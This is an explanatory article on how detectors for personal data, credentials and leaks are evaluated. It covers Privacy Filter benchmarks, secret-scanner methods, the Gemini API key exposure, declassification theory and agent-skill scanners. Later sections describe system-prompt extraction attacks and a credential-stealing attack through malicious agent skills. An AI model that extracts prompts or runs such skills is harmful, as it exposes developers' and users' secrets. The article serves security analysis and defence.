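OpenAI's main test of Privacy Filter used PII-Masking-300k, a collection of synthetic text in several languages. Counted token by token, precision was 0.940, recall 0.980 and F1 0.960. OpenAI then reviewed spans that the model had flagged but that weren't labelled in the dataset, and GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of them as personal data. Human reviewers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with them all. Excluding the disputed spans raised F1 to 0.974.

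This review almost entirely concerned precision. OpenAI also tried the procedure on spans that the dataset had labelled but the model had not flagged. GPT-5.4 and the human reviewers agreed on only 85% of these, so OpenAI made no corrections to them. The benchmark also does not test every detector on unfamiliar text. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which describes a rival detector, excludes it because several public detectors had been trained on part of it. OpenAI says Privacy Filter was not.

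The result was very different on SPY, a synthetic collection of legal questions and medical consultations. SPY counts only information about the question's author as personal data and ignores everyone else in the text. It also contains unusual types of account number. OpenAI tested the model as released, then fine-tuned it on increasing shares of SPY's training data:

| Share of training data used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
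|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| 1% | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| 50% | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.983 |

OpenAI attributes the low precision to the rule about authors and the lower recall to the account numbers. Before fine-tuning, about 59% of the tokens that Privacy Filter flagged had no label in SPY. Many would have been real names and phone numbers belonging to other people. The missed account numbers were a recognition problem, because the model didn't know their formats.

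Most of the gap in F1 came from low precision. If fine-tuning on 10% of the data had raised only recall, to 0.960, F1 would have gone from 0.545 to about 0.58. Raising only precision, to 0.963, would have brought F1 to about 0.87. OpenAI doesn't publish a breakdown of the errors, so the different label policy may not explain every false positive, but it is the only cause OpenAI gives for them.

SPY's policy isn't obviously better than Privacy Filter's. If a tenant asks a legal forum for advice and names the landlord, SPY would label the tenant's name but not the landlord's. That may suit a forum whose operators want to protect the people who write to it. But the landlord never chose to appear there and might well want the name masked, and SPY would count masking it as a false positive.

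Fine-tuning could teach the model SPY's policy because text often shows who its author is, through words such as "I" and "my". If a message would read the same whoever received it, the text has no such clues for applying a rule about recipients. The size of the improvement may also depend on the test. The training and validation examples came from the same synthetic collection, which makes the rule easier to learn than it would be from an organisation's real messages.

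Uppala had much less success fine-tuning a different model, XLM-RoBERTa, on SPY's medical half, where F1 reached only 0.477 with up to 3,592 examples. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Uppala trained for three passes through the data and scored whole spans, while OpenAI's best model on 10% of the data came after 39 passes and was scored on tokens. Still, a few labelled examples may not take every detector to 0.96.

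Uppala's results for Privacy Filter as released broadly agree with OpenAI's. When only exact span matches were counted, its precision was 0.324 on the medical text and 0.314 on the legal text, with recall of about 0.82 on both. Its F1 was 0.464 on the medical text and 0.453 on the legal text, compared with 0.273 and 0.285 for Presidio.

On other datasets, label policy can also lower recall. Hsu and Berlin scored the same detector output on the relabelled messages against both their own labels and the original ones. Recall for Social Security numbers was 92% under their labels and 24% under the originals. Much of the difference comes from strings like YV9022888, which the original dataset labels even without supporting words. Hsu and Berlin's labels are also open to dispute. Two language models reviewed a sample of the disagreements and agreed with their labels in about 70% of cases.

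### Doctors' notes in Dutch

Detectors sometimes over-redact for reasons unrelated to label policy. In *MedDeID*, Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) studied tools that remove personal data from medical notes before researchers use them. They trained one model on 4,470 notes from Antwerp University Hospital. They then compared it with several other detectors, including Privacy Filter, on 300 other notes from the hospital and 100 from a Belgian general practice. All the notes were in Dutch.

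On the general practice notes, Privacy Filter redacted 11.46% of the characters that weren't part of any personal data, while the hospital-trained model redacted 0.29%. Privacy Filter also missed more personal data, catching 66.9% of the identifying characters compared with 87.0% for the hospital-trained model.

OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may do worse on text that isn't in English, so Dutch is an obvious suspect. But the results for the same detector on other texts make it an incomplete explanation:

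| Text | Language | Non-personal characters redacted by Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|
| General practice notes | Dutch | 11.46% |
| Hospital notes | Dutch | 0.61% |
| Synthetic medical notes | Dutch | 0.52% |
| Synthetic medical notes (Technetium-I) | English | 0.87% |
| Synthetic medical queries (ASQ-PHI) | English | 1.19% |

Privacy Filter over-redacted less on the Dutch hospital notes than on either of these English collections. Language alone can't explain the nearly nineteenfold difference between the two sets of Dutch notes, so something about the general practice notes must matter too. Deidentify, a tool built for Dutch medical records, also over-redacted more on those notes, with its over-redaction rate rising from 0.56% on the hospital notes to 5.73%. Dutch may still have contributed, perhaps in combination with the way the general practice notes were written. The study had no English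 general practice notes, so it couldn't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the writing.

The 11.46% figure is also quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.03% to 20.33%. The wide range suggests that a minority of notes accounted for much of the damage. One physician-researcher annotated all 100 notes, and the team used Privacy Filter without tuning it for medical text. They also ran every detector's output through their own post-processing, which joins neighbouring detections and treats repeated information consistently within a note. This might have multiplied some of Privacy Filter's mistakes, though the other detectors' output was processed the same way.

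Almost all the excess, 11.30 of the 11.46 percentage points, came from spans that didn't overlap any annotated personal data. These are mainly recognition errors, and the hospital-trained model shows that suitable training can avoid most of them. Norm errors don't appear in this measure because it excludes characters that belong to personal data. Masking a patient's real phone number counts towards recall in the study, which is right for a research archive, but it would be a norm error in a message to the patient's doctor.

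### What an overall F1 score hides

Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, built a synthetic benchmark with 51 types of personal data in 25 languages and ran five detectors on 1,000 of its records. They counted a detection as correct if it overlapped a labelled item of the same type. On that basis, F1 was 0.195 for Presidio, 0.320 for GLiNER and 0.512 for Privacy Filter. Two general-purpose language models did better, with 0.597 for GPT-4.1 and 0.636 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. (Neither is among the strongest models today.)

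Privacy Filter's F1 score of 0.512 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated it. It fell to 0.171 when they required exact boundaries, because the filter often found the right item but masked too much or too little of it. When they gave all 51 types equal weight, the score was 0.254, because Privacy Filter has only eight broad categories and does poorly on many of the types.

The benchmark also divides personal data into three tiers of sensitivity. The high tier includes health, religion and date of birth, the middle tier includes names and phone numbers, and the low tier includes facts such as city or job title. Presidio's recall was 0.23 in the low tier but 0.07 in the high tier. The other four detectors had their best recall in the high tier, including 0.57 for Privacy Filter and 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Vats and colleagues caution that much of Privacy Filter's result came from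 its broad labels for account and identity numbers, and that it had difficulty with categories such as religion.

Presidio also found only 2% of partial items, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, compared with 23% of items written out in full. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items. A company that compared only overall scores would see that Presidio was weaker, but not that it missed nearly all partial identifiers and most health data.

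The scores make the tiers look more reliable than they are. Two people who checked a sample agreed on the tier 90.5% of the time, but most items had an obvious answer. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25.

These breakdowns cover recall only. A false alarm doesn't correspond to any labelled item, so it has no tier, and the benchmark can't show which kinds of harmless text each detector flags most. REDACT does record whether an item is "disclosed", meaning that it states a fact about a person. "Religion: Hindu" in an employee's record counts as disclosed, while the word "Religion" in a policy on hate speech does not. The field doesn't record whether the reader should have the information, so a detector that flagged every entry in a staff directory would score perfectly.

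In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson and colleagues separate text that a tool must always mask, such as an API key, from text whose sensitivity depends on context. A phone number, for example, may be harmless in a public directory but sensitive in a medical record. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 out of 1 on the benchmark, and large language models equipped with extra tools averaged 0.71.

But the scoring doesn't test whether a tool handles contextual items correctly. A tool that neatly masks a contextual item normally neither gains nor loses points, and if all the labelled items in a document are contextual, masking them earns credit. The makers chose this so that disputed cases wouldn't distort the score, but it means a tool can score high while making any number of norm errors.

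### When the masked text is what the reader needs

OpenAI's model card has the sentence "Call him at 123 456 7890." Privacy Filter replaces the number with a placeholder, so nobody reading the output can make the call. The replacement changes only a few characters, and it isn't an error under the usual measures of detection, since the filter found a real phone number.

The clinic's appointment line is an extreme case because it contains only a name, a phone number and a time, so a filter that masked all three would remove all the information. The doctor would have to look up the patient in another system, if there was one. A longer note with one date missing might cause a worse problem, because it would still look usable. OpenAI warns that excessive redaction in fields such as medicine and law can remove material that people need for a review or a decision.

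Hellemans and colleagues try to preserve some of this information by replacing it instead of masking it. Their software moves all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, so an operation and a relapse three weeks later stay three weeks apart. It gives an adult's age in whole years but a newborn's in days, because "0 years old" is of little use to a paediatrician. These replacements work well for research that needs the intervals but not the patient's identity. They would be useless for Whitfield's appointment, because a changed date would send the patient to the clinic on the wrong day.

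Uppala considers a bias towards recall desirable where missing personal data is worse than masking too much. That is reasonable for a dataset about to be published on the web, because its readers don't need anyone's phone number. But in a reply to Whitfield, who asked when the appointment is, masking the time wouldn't protect Whitfield and might cause a missed appointment. Many uses fall between these two. For example, answering a question sent to an outside AI model may require some of the personal data in it, but not all. *PII-Bench* (2025) tests systems that try to mask only the personal data that isn't needed for the answer.

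## When is a string that looks like a credential really a secret?

Credentials aren't much easier for an automated check to judge than phone numbers, even though a staff directory exists to give out phone numbers and hardly any system exists to give out passwords. Program code is full of long, random-looking strings that don't grant access to anything, and developers put some working keys on public web pages because the pages wouldn't work without them. Secret scanners, which look for credentials, use up to four kinds of evidence: the format of a string, how random it looks, the words around it, and whether a provider accepts it.

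### Format

Many providers issue keys in a distinctive format. Google's standard API keys start with "AIza", for example, so a scanner can search for that prefix. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, quote a regular expression for keys from the payment company Stripe:

```
(?i)(sk|pk)_(test|live)_[0-9a-z]{10,32}
```

The "(?i)" makes the pattern ignore case. The rest matches "sk" or "pk", then "test" or "live", then 10 to 32 letters or digits. A match shows that a string has the format of a Stripe key, but not that Stripe issued it. As Basak and colleagues point out, "sk_live_" followed by a row of 1s also matches.

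The expression also matches both secret and publishable Stripe keys without distinguishing them. Secret keys, marked "sk", belong on the company's own server, while publishable keys, marked "pk", go in the checkout page that every customer's browser downloads. A scanner could easily have a separate rule for each prefix. Google's format doesn't show whether a key is meant to be secret.

### Entropy

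Some credentials have no distinctive format, so scanners also look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

```
H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ
```

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and H is in bits per character. In "testtest", half the characters are t, a quarter are e and a quarter are s:

```
H = −(½ log₂ ½ + ¼ log₂ ¼ + ¼ log₂ ¼) = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5
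```

In "q7Rk2xVm", all eight characters are different, so each has a share of one eighth:

```
H = −8 × (⅛ log₂ ⅛) = 3
```

The random string scores 3, twice as high as the dummy one. But "computer" also scores 3, because it too has eight different characters. The score doesn't depend on the order of the characters or whether they spell a word. Basak and colleagues give a longer example, "ThisIsAReallyLongString", which scores about 4.1 bits, almost the same as the jumble of 47 letters and digits they compare it with.

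Length also limits the score, so an eight-character string can't score above 3. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a scanning method with a threshold of 3.5 bits. No string shorter than 12 characters can reach that threshold, so the method would miss an ordinary short password. A high score shows only that a string has varied characters, which is true of an API key but also of a hash, a string that software calculates from a file or other data, often to identify it. The version-control program Git labels every saved change with a hash, and Basak and colleagues found that scanners reported many of these labels as secrets.

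### Surrounding words

A random string assigned to a variable called `subscriptionKey` is more likely to be a credential than the same string on its own. Gorijala's method therefore requires both high entropy and a suggestive name, unless the string matches a known provider's format.

Privacy Filter relies on clues in the surrounding text to detect secrets as well as personal data. In OpenAI's tests with short examples, it found 36% of secrets when there was no clue, 71% when a clue came before the secret and 42% when one came after it.

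But names can mislead a scanner. One tool in Basak and colleagues' study, Whispers, had a rule for anything ending in "key" or "token", which flagged placeholders such as "testkey" and "sampletoken". TruffleHog, a popular open-source scanner, looked for GitLab tokens near the word "gitlab" and mistook "add-a-file-using-the-", part of the address of a GitLab help page, for one. Names can also disappear, because developers usually run software that shortens a web application's code before they publish it, which might turn `subscriptionKey` into `b`.

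A name that suggests a credential probably reflects what the programmer thought the string was for, but the string may not work or may not need to be secret. For example, `mapsKey` would be a sensible name for a key that belongs on a public page.

### Live verification

A scanner can also try the key. TruffleHog tests an AWS key by sending AWS a harmless request for the caller's identity. If AWS accepts the request, the key works.

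In Basak and colleagues' tests, verification raised TruffleHog's precision from 6% to 90% and cut its output from about 91,000 alerts to 611. At that precision, roughly 550 of the remaining alerts were correct, compared with 5,426 before. Some of the lost results were probably keys that their owners had already revoked. Reporting a revoked key is less urgent than reporting one that works, but it can still be useful because the owner learns of the leak.

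Verification can produce both false positives and false negatives. TruffleHog marked some dummy server addresses as verified, and it doesn't report a working key if the provider's server is unreachable. Gorijala avoids verification because the requests leave log entries with the provider and can set off security alerts.

Even perfect verification wouldn't show that anyone meant the key to be private. The key on a store's map page works because customers' browsers need it to load the map. (Some scanners also examine what a program does with a key, such as where it sends it.)

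### Which harmless matches are which kind of error?

| Harmless match | Error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder or documentation example | Recognition | It has never opened anything |
| Hash or generated identifier | Recognition | It identifies something but gives no access |
| Working test credential for a system with only invented data | Norm | It gives access, but to nothing that needs protecting |
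| Browser map key or publishable payment key | Norm | It works, and its owner wants visitors' browsers to have it |

Live verification can remove most recognition errors, because no provider will accept a placeholder or a hash. Norm errors would remain, because a scanner that reported only verified keys would still report a working map key that was meant to be public.

The test credentials in the table are harmless only if the test system has nothing worth protecting. Gorijala found several applications whose test and production versions contained the same credentials. A check that ignored everything labelled "test" would have missed working production credentials in those cases.

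Some identifiers are harmless alone but useful to an attacker in combination. A program using the method Gorijala describes needs four items to get an access token from Microsoft's Azure login service: a client ID, a client secret, a tenant ID and the address of the resource it will use. Only the client secret has to stay private. Gorijala used all four, plus a second key that was also in the page's code, to retrieve users' profiles from one application. Of 86 applications that exposed an Azure secret, 63 had all four items in the same code.

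Gorijala therefore counted 249 of the harmless identifiers separately, neither as secrets nor as false positives. SecretSifter, Gorijala's own scanner, reported all 249. Its published precision is 86.3%, from 151 correct detections and 24 false positives. If the 249 identifiers had counted as false positives, it would have been 36% (151/424). Listing the identifiers next to a leaked client secret is useful because it shows how much an attacker could do. But an alert about a client ID in an application that leaks nothing else would be a norm error.

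### Tests on stored code and live websites

In 2023, Basak and colleagues tested nine scanners on SecretBench, a benchmark drawn from 818 public GitHub repositories. Two people had labelled its 97,479 candidate strings by hand and found 15,084 real secrets. About 80% of the false candidates were random strings and harmless identifiers, so the main difficulty was recognising whether a string was a credential.

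GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, at 75%, but its recall was only 36%. Gitleaks, an open-source scanner, had the highest recall, at 88%, with precision of 46%. At the other extreme, SpectralOps raised more than 1.5 million alerts, of which 4,777 were correct. (Recall here means the share of unique secrets that a tool found anywhere in the right repository.)

These results describe versions of the tools that are now more than three years old. The benchmark also favours Gitleaks and TruffleHog, because its makers used them to find the candidates. A secret that neither tool could detect was left out of the benchmark, so it couldn't lower their recall.

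Gorijala's study is much more recent and covers code that websites send to visitors' browsers. Scanning the stored source code can miss credentials there, because build software may insert them later. During an authorised security review of about 2,000 web applications at one organisation, Gorijala found live credentials in 113. The benchmark has 194 credentials from those applications:

| Scanner | False positives | Precision | Recall |
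|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 24 | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| TruffleHog | 8 | 89.9% | 36.6% |
| SecretFinder | 1,402 | 4.3% | 32.5% |
| JSluice | 89 | 41.1% | 32.0% |
| Titus | 11 | 78.4% | 20.6% |
| JSMiner | 6 | 66.7% | 6.2% |
| Nuclei | 0 | 100.0% | 3.6% |
| Sensitive Discoverer | 8 | 46.7% | 3.6% |
| Cariddi | 0 | 100.0% | 1.0% |

Most of SecretFinder's 1,402 false positives were recognition errors. Its general patterns matched hashes in file names, labels for parts of the page and standard terms from the Angular web framework. Nuclei and Cariddi produced no false positives, but they found only seven and two credentials respectively.

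The ranking is less reliable than its precise scores make it look. The top-ranked scanner is Gorijala's own, although Gorijala tested a version released before the benchmark existed. Gorijala also gave four of the other scanners extra rules for common types of credential in the benchmark. On a subset of 129 credentials, these rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7.0% to 49.6%, so a scanner's score depends greatly on which formats it has rules for. Yet those four scanners found none of the 54 Azure subscription keys or 37 encrypted configurations, both of which the extra rules were supposed to cover. Gorijala attributes this to the absence of these formats from the tools' standard rules, which doesn't explain why the added rules failed.

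The labels also involved judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed candidates, and people reviewed them and added others it had missed. GPT-5.5, using the same definition of a secret, agreed with 207 of Claude's 247 candidates, or 84%. The benchmark counts six Google API keys as secrets, although Gorijala lists Google Maps keys among the credentials that many web applications need in the browser. Whether those six were dangerous depends on which Google services each could call.

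OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on CredData, a collection of code files containing strings that look like credentials. After OpenAI corrected some of the labels, the model caught 96.5% of the secret tokens (recall), and 75.0% of the tokens it flagged were labelled as secrets (precision). Recall may have been much higher here than on OpenAI's short examples because code often has a name such as `api_key` just before the value.

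OpenAI's definition of a secret excludes placeholders and example keys, and OpenAI designed its training data to teach the model to tell real secrets from fake ones. It still warns that the model may mask hashes, placeholders and sample credentials, which would be recognition errors. The model's precision of 0.750 can't be compared directly with the 75% for GitHub's scanner, because OpenAI counted tokens and Basak and colleagues counted alerts, on different code.

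### How Google's public keys became secrets

For more than a decade, Google told developers that its API keys weren't secrets. The security checklist for Firebase, its platform for building apps, says that "API keys for Firebase services are not secret", as PPC Land reported. Google also told developers using Google Maps to put the key in the page's HTML, where any visitor can read it. This was reasonable because the keys identified which project to bill and didn't control access to private data.

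The keys became more powerful when Google introduced an API for its Gemini AI models. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, explains how a harmless key could become dangerous:

1. A developer creates a key for Google Maps and puts it on a public web page.
2. Later, a colleague turns on the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project, perhaps to try out a prototype.
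3. If the key is unrestricted, which was the default, it now works for Gemini too. Google doesn't warn the developer.

Anyone could then copy the key from the page, use Gemini at the owner's expense, and read any files the owner had uploaded through the Gemini API.

Leon works for Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog. The company searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live Google keys that also worked for Gemini. Their owners included banks, security companies, recruitment firms and Google itself. One of Google's own keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. According to Willison (2026), the company checked the keys by requesting a list of models from Gemini. A successful request shows that a key works for Gemini, but not that its owner had stored anything private there.

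Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December. By 12 December it had begun blocking exposed keys from Gemini. Truffle Security published its findings in February 2026, after its 90-day deadline had passed. On the day of publication, the Firebase checklist still included advice that developers could safely put the keys in their apps, with no exception for projects that used Gemini.

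Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) mentions a Reddit post about $82,000 in charges within 48 hours and a developer who reported a million-dollar bill. Both figures come from the developers themselves and don't show how common such losses were.

Google has since changed how the keys work. In May 2026, it began blocking unrestricted keys that had been unused for a long time. On 19 June, the Gemini API stopped accepting any unrestricted key, as Google announced. New keys from Google AI Studio, its site for Gemini developers, are "authorization keys", which by default work only for Gemini. Google now tells developers to treat a Gemini key like a password and never put one in a web page or mobile app.

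Google also planned to stop accepting all the older standard keys for Gemini in September 2026, but it isn't clear whether it did so on time. *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, a guide from the security company Abbi Labs updated on 29 November, still advises developers to restrict the old key or create a new one if their Gemini requests have started failing. Restricting the old key wouldn't help if Google now refused every standard key, so either the deadline slipped or the guide is out of date.

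Maps and Firebase keys still belong in the browser. Abbi Labs recommends limiting each key to the services its page needs. Owners can also limit a Maps key to their own website, but a program can fake the header Google uses to identify which website a request comes from.

A scanner that read only the web page couldn't have detected when one of these keys became dangerous, because neither the string nor the page changed. An alert about the key would have been a norm error before that point and correct afterwards. Google's June change made many of these keys useless for Gemini again, also without altering the strings. To judge such a key, a scanner needs information about which services the key can call. TruffleHog can now provide part of that information by testing whether Google keys have access to Gemini.

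The change also affects the exceptions developers write for their scanners. A company that had told its scanner to ignore its Maps key would have got no warning when the key began to work for Gemini. It would be safer to record the reason for the exception, such as "this key works only for Maps", and check whether it still holds whenever somebody turns on a new service.

### System prompts

People also disagree about whether system prompts are secret. A system prompt is the text a developer gives an AI model before a conversation to set out its task and rules. Users don't normally see it, but they can sometimes get the model to repeat it. Many companies keep their system prompts confidential, but Anthropic publishes the ones for its Claude apps.

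Some tests count any disclosure as a leak. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito measure how often attackers can recover a system prompt. They count an attack as successful if the recovered text matches the prompt closely enough, whatever the prompt contains. This is a sensible way to measure extraction, but a developer who uses the same rule as a privacy check is assuming that the prompt is meant to be secret.

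OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. But it tells developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. The main dangers it identifies are credentials in the prompt and access rules that only the prompt enforces. Attackers can often work out many of a system's rules from its behaviour, without seeing the prompt's exact wording.

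Suppose the system prompt for Dana Whitfield's clinic tells the scheduling assistant to offer appointments between 8:00 and 17:00. Revealing that would harm nobody. If the prompt also contains the password to the appointment database, revealing the password is a leak, and the clinic should move it somewhere the model can't repeat it. If the prompt tells the assistant not to discuss other patients, the instruction isn't sensitive, but the clinic shouldn't depend on it to protect their records. The appointment software should refuse to give the assistant records that the person asking isn't allowed to see.

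OWASP's advice is about security and doesn't cover whether a company may keep a prompt confidential for other reasons, such as to stop competitors from copying a prompt it spent months refining. For that company, a test is right to flag any disclosure, but if a developer has already published the prompt, the same flag is a norm error. The model's output alone doesn't show which case applies, so the developer has to specify whether the prompt is confidential. A credential inside the prompt needs its own check, which should apply even if the developer is happy to publish the rest.

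## How can a scanner tell a data leak from software doing its job?

Some scanners examine what a program does as well as the text, including where the program gets sensitive data and where it sends it. But much useful software sends sensitive data somewhere, so these scanners need a definition of a leak that doesn't include every such transfer. Researchers in programming-language security have worked on that problem for decades.

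### Noninterference

Suppose a program has both secret and public inputs, and anyone can see its output. The program satisfies *noninterference* if changing only the secret inputs never changes the public output. An observer then learns nothing about the secrets, because the output would have been the same whatever they were. The computer scientist Andrei Sabelfeld gives a formal version in the lecture slides *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice*:

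```
if    M1 =L M2   and   ⟨M1, c⟩ ⇓ M1′   and   ⟨M2, c⟩ ⇓ M2′
then  M1′ =L M2′
```

Here c is the program, M1 and M2 are two memory states before it runs, and M1′ and M2′ are the corresponding states when it finishes. The sign =L means that two states agree on everything public (L stands for "low" secrecy). If two runs start with the same public data, they must end with the same public data, even if their secrets differ.

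A password checker fails this test because its public result depends on the secret. If somebody types "tulip", the checker lets them in when the stored password is "tulip" but rejects them when it is "daisy". Any working password checker has to release some information this way. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that even a failed attempt does so, because the person learns one string that isn't the password.

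A program that reports an average salary fails too. If three employees earn 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000, it prints 50,000. If the highest salary were 90,000 instead, it would print 60,000.

The scheduling assistant at Dana Whitfield's clinic has the same problem, since moving Whitfield's appointment changes the reply that Whitfield gets. The clinic could fix this violation by treating Whitfield's record as secret from other patients but not from Whitfield. Noninterference would then require that replies to Whitfield never depend on other patients' records. But if Whitfield asks to reschedule, the assistant has to offer the times that are still free, which depend on other patients' appointments.

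### Four questions about deliberate release

Computer scientists call the deliberate release of secret information *declassification*. Sabelfeld and Sands classify the policies that control it along four dimensions. A company could write a rule for its salary program under each one:

| Dimension | Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| What | Which information may the program release? | The average, and nothing more about the salaries |
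| Who | Who controls the release? | Only the payroll department chooses whose salaries to include |
| Where | Which part of the system may release it, and to which level of secrecy? | Only the reporting module may pass it to staff |
| When | At what time, or after which event? | Only after the year's payroll has closed |

The "what" rule is harder to enforce than it looks. Sabelfeld's slides include a program that copies one employee's salary over everyone else's before it calculates the average:

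```
h2 := h1; … ; hn := h1;
avg := declassify((h1 + … + hn)/n, low);
```

The variables h1 to hn hold the salaries, and `declassify` marks the expression that the program may release. If h1 is 40,000, the "average" is also 40,000, so the program publishes one person's salary.

Sabelfeld and Myers proposed a definition that rules this out in *A Model for Delimited Information Release* (2004). It keeps the noninterference test but compares only starting states that also agree on the value of every expression marked for release. Lux and Mantel (2009) explain that this value is taken from the initial state, before the program has changed anything. For example, a payroll of 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 has the same average as one with the first and last salaries swapped, so the test compares the two. The program that averages the original salaries prints 50,000 for both and passes. The copying program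 fails because it prints 40,000 for one and 60,000 for the other.

The "who" dimension concerns who controls the release, not who receives the information. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, call declassification robust if attackers can't affect what a program releases or whether it releases anything. A salary program that let any employee choose which group to average wouldn't be robust, because someone could ask for the "average" of a single colleague. Full robustness is too strict for many systems, such as a password checker, which has to let an untrusted person choose the guess. They therefore also define a weaker version that gives untrusted users limited influence.

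"Where" can mean a place in the code or a route between secrecy levels. If only the reporting module may release the average, the rest of the payroll software must still satisfy noninterference. This scheme represents the recipient, one of the five parameters in contextual integrity, mainly as the secrecy level that the information reaches.

Rules about when a program may release a secret can depend on an event, so that a software key, for example, is released only after the customer has paid. They can also depend on how long an attacker would need to work out the secret, which matters for hashed passwords. Under delimited release, if no two passwords share a hash, a policy that allows a program to publish a password's hash also allows it to publish the password, even though working backwards from the hash may be impractical.

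Releases that are safe individually can also reveal a secret in combination. Suppose the company publishes the average of 50,000, the highest-paid of the three employees leaves, and the company then publishes an average of 45,000 for the other two. If their pay hasn't changed, anyone can calculate what the third person earned:

3 × 50,000 − 2 × 45,000 = 60,000

Both averages are accurate, and nobody has tampered with the payroll. If the policy allows both averages, delimited release doesn't stop someone from calculating the missing salary from them. A rule of one average per year wouldn't help either if only one person left that year. The company would need a rule about the combination, such as waiting until several people have joined or left before releasing another average.

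Sabelfeld and Sands describe a similar problem with a policy that lets a shop's software release at most four digits of a card number per purchase. An attacker who can choose which four could collect all sixteen digits over four purchases.

A detector that checks only the output would miss these leaks. The figure 50,000 looks the same whether it is an average or one person's salary, and it doesn't show which other averages the reader has seen.

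### When a program has to disclose something

A program that never releases anything satisfies every limit on disclosure. Chong (2012), in *Required Information Release*, points out that many systems must release information. For example, a card receipt must show the last four digits of the customer's card, and an auction system must announce the winning bid.

Chong's definition requires the intended reader to be able to learn the information, and a program can fail this requirement even when its output contains the right digits. In one of Chong's examples, the program prints every number from 0 to 9,999 in order. The output includes the last four digits of the card, but it is the same for every card, so the reader learns nothing from it and the program satisfies noninterference.

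Chong combines the two kinds of rule into *bounded release*, which sets a minimum and a maximum for what a program reveals. For a receipt, both could be the last four digits. For the clinic's assistant, the minimum might be Whitfield's appointment time when Whitfield asks for it, and the maximum might allow nothing from another patient's record except which times are taken. A filter that masked every name, number and time would stay within the maximum but fail to meet the minimum, because it would hide Whitfield's own appointment time.

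### Android apps and the user's intention

Researchers studying Android phones had the same difficulty in the early 2010s. Taint tracking attaches a label to sensitive data, such as the phone's location, and keeps the label on the data as an app copies or changes it. It reports when labelled data leaves the phone. TaintDroid, a 2010 system, did this while apps were running. But this method also reports a map app that sends the phone's location because the user wants a map of the area.

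In 2013, Yang, Yang and colleagues, in *AppIntent*, argued that transmission alone doesn't show a leak and that a better question is whether the user intended it. They thought it almost impossible to answer this automatically, so they built a tool to help a human analyst:

1. AppIntent searches the app's code for possible routes by which sensitive data could leave the phone.
2. It works out which inputs, such as tapping particular buttons, would make the app follow each route.
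3. It runs the app with those inputs and shows the analyst the resulting screens.

In one app, the screens show a user choosing a text message, tapping "forward", entering a recipient and tapping "send", so the user plainly intends to transmit the message. Tapsnake, a simple snake game, sends the phone's location to a third party, although the gameplay doesn't depend on location.

Yang and colleagues tested 750 known malicious apps and 1,000 popular free ones. AppIntent and TaintDroid both reported 151 of the same cases, and 20 of these turned out to be intended. The type of data was a poor guide to the verdict. In the malicious apps, the analysts classified 46 transmissions of location as unintended and 4 as intended. In the popular apps, all 13 were intended. (The paper gives inconsistent overall totals, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

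Three Android experts also judged 100 of the cases from the screens, and all three agreed with the researchers on 98. The other two cases involved the phone's IMEI, a number that identifies the device. Two of the experts thought the apps needed the IMEI to function, while the researchers saw no direct connection with anything the user experienced.

A user's intention isn't always enough to determine whether an output is a leak, because the user may deliberately forward a message that a friend sent in confidence. Under contextual integrity, the friend's expectations also matter.

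Later systems tried to automate more of the judgement. *LeakSemantic* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) aimed to find abnormal transmissions automatically. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) judged transmissions by what the app was for, rather than by what the user wanted at that moment. They used the app's name, description and screens to identify transmissions that its function didn't require.

### Scanners for agent skills

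The problem now arises with agent skills, which extend an AI agent with a file of instructions in ordinary language, often accompanied by scripts and reference documents. An agent loads a skill when a task seems to call for it. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it, according to Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*.

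Skills can run with access to the user's files, passwords and network connection, and some are malicious. Li and colleagues describe an attack in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in a major marketplace to steal credentials. Marketplaces now scan skills and label them as safe or suspicious.

These scanners have little to compare a skill's behaviour with. ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI shut down in 2024, could perform only the operations listed in a manifest that had passed review. A skill can list the tools it expects to use, but the standard doesn't require a list or enforce one. Li and colleagues argue that without a binding declaration of what a skill needs, nobody can verify whether the limits on it are adequate.

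For *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. The marketplaces' own scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory.

Scanners disagreed even when they checked the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner, and just 33 by all five.

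### Checking a skill against its project

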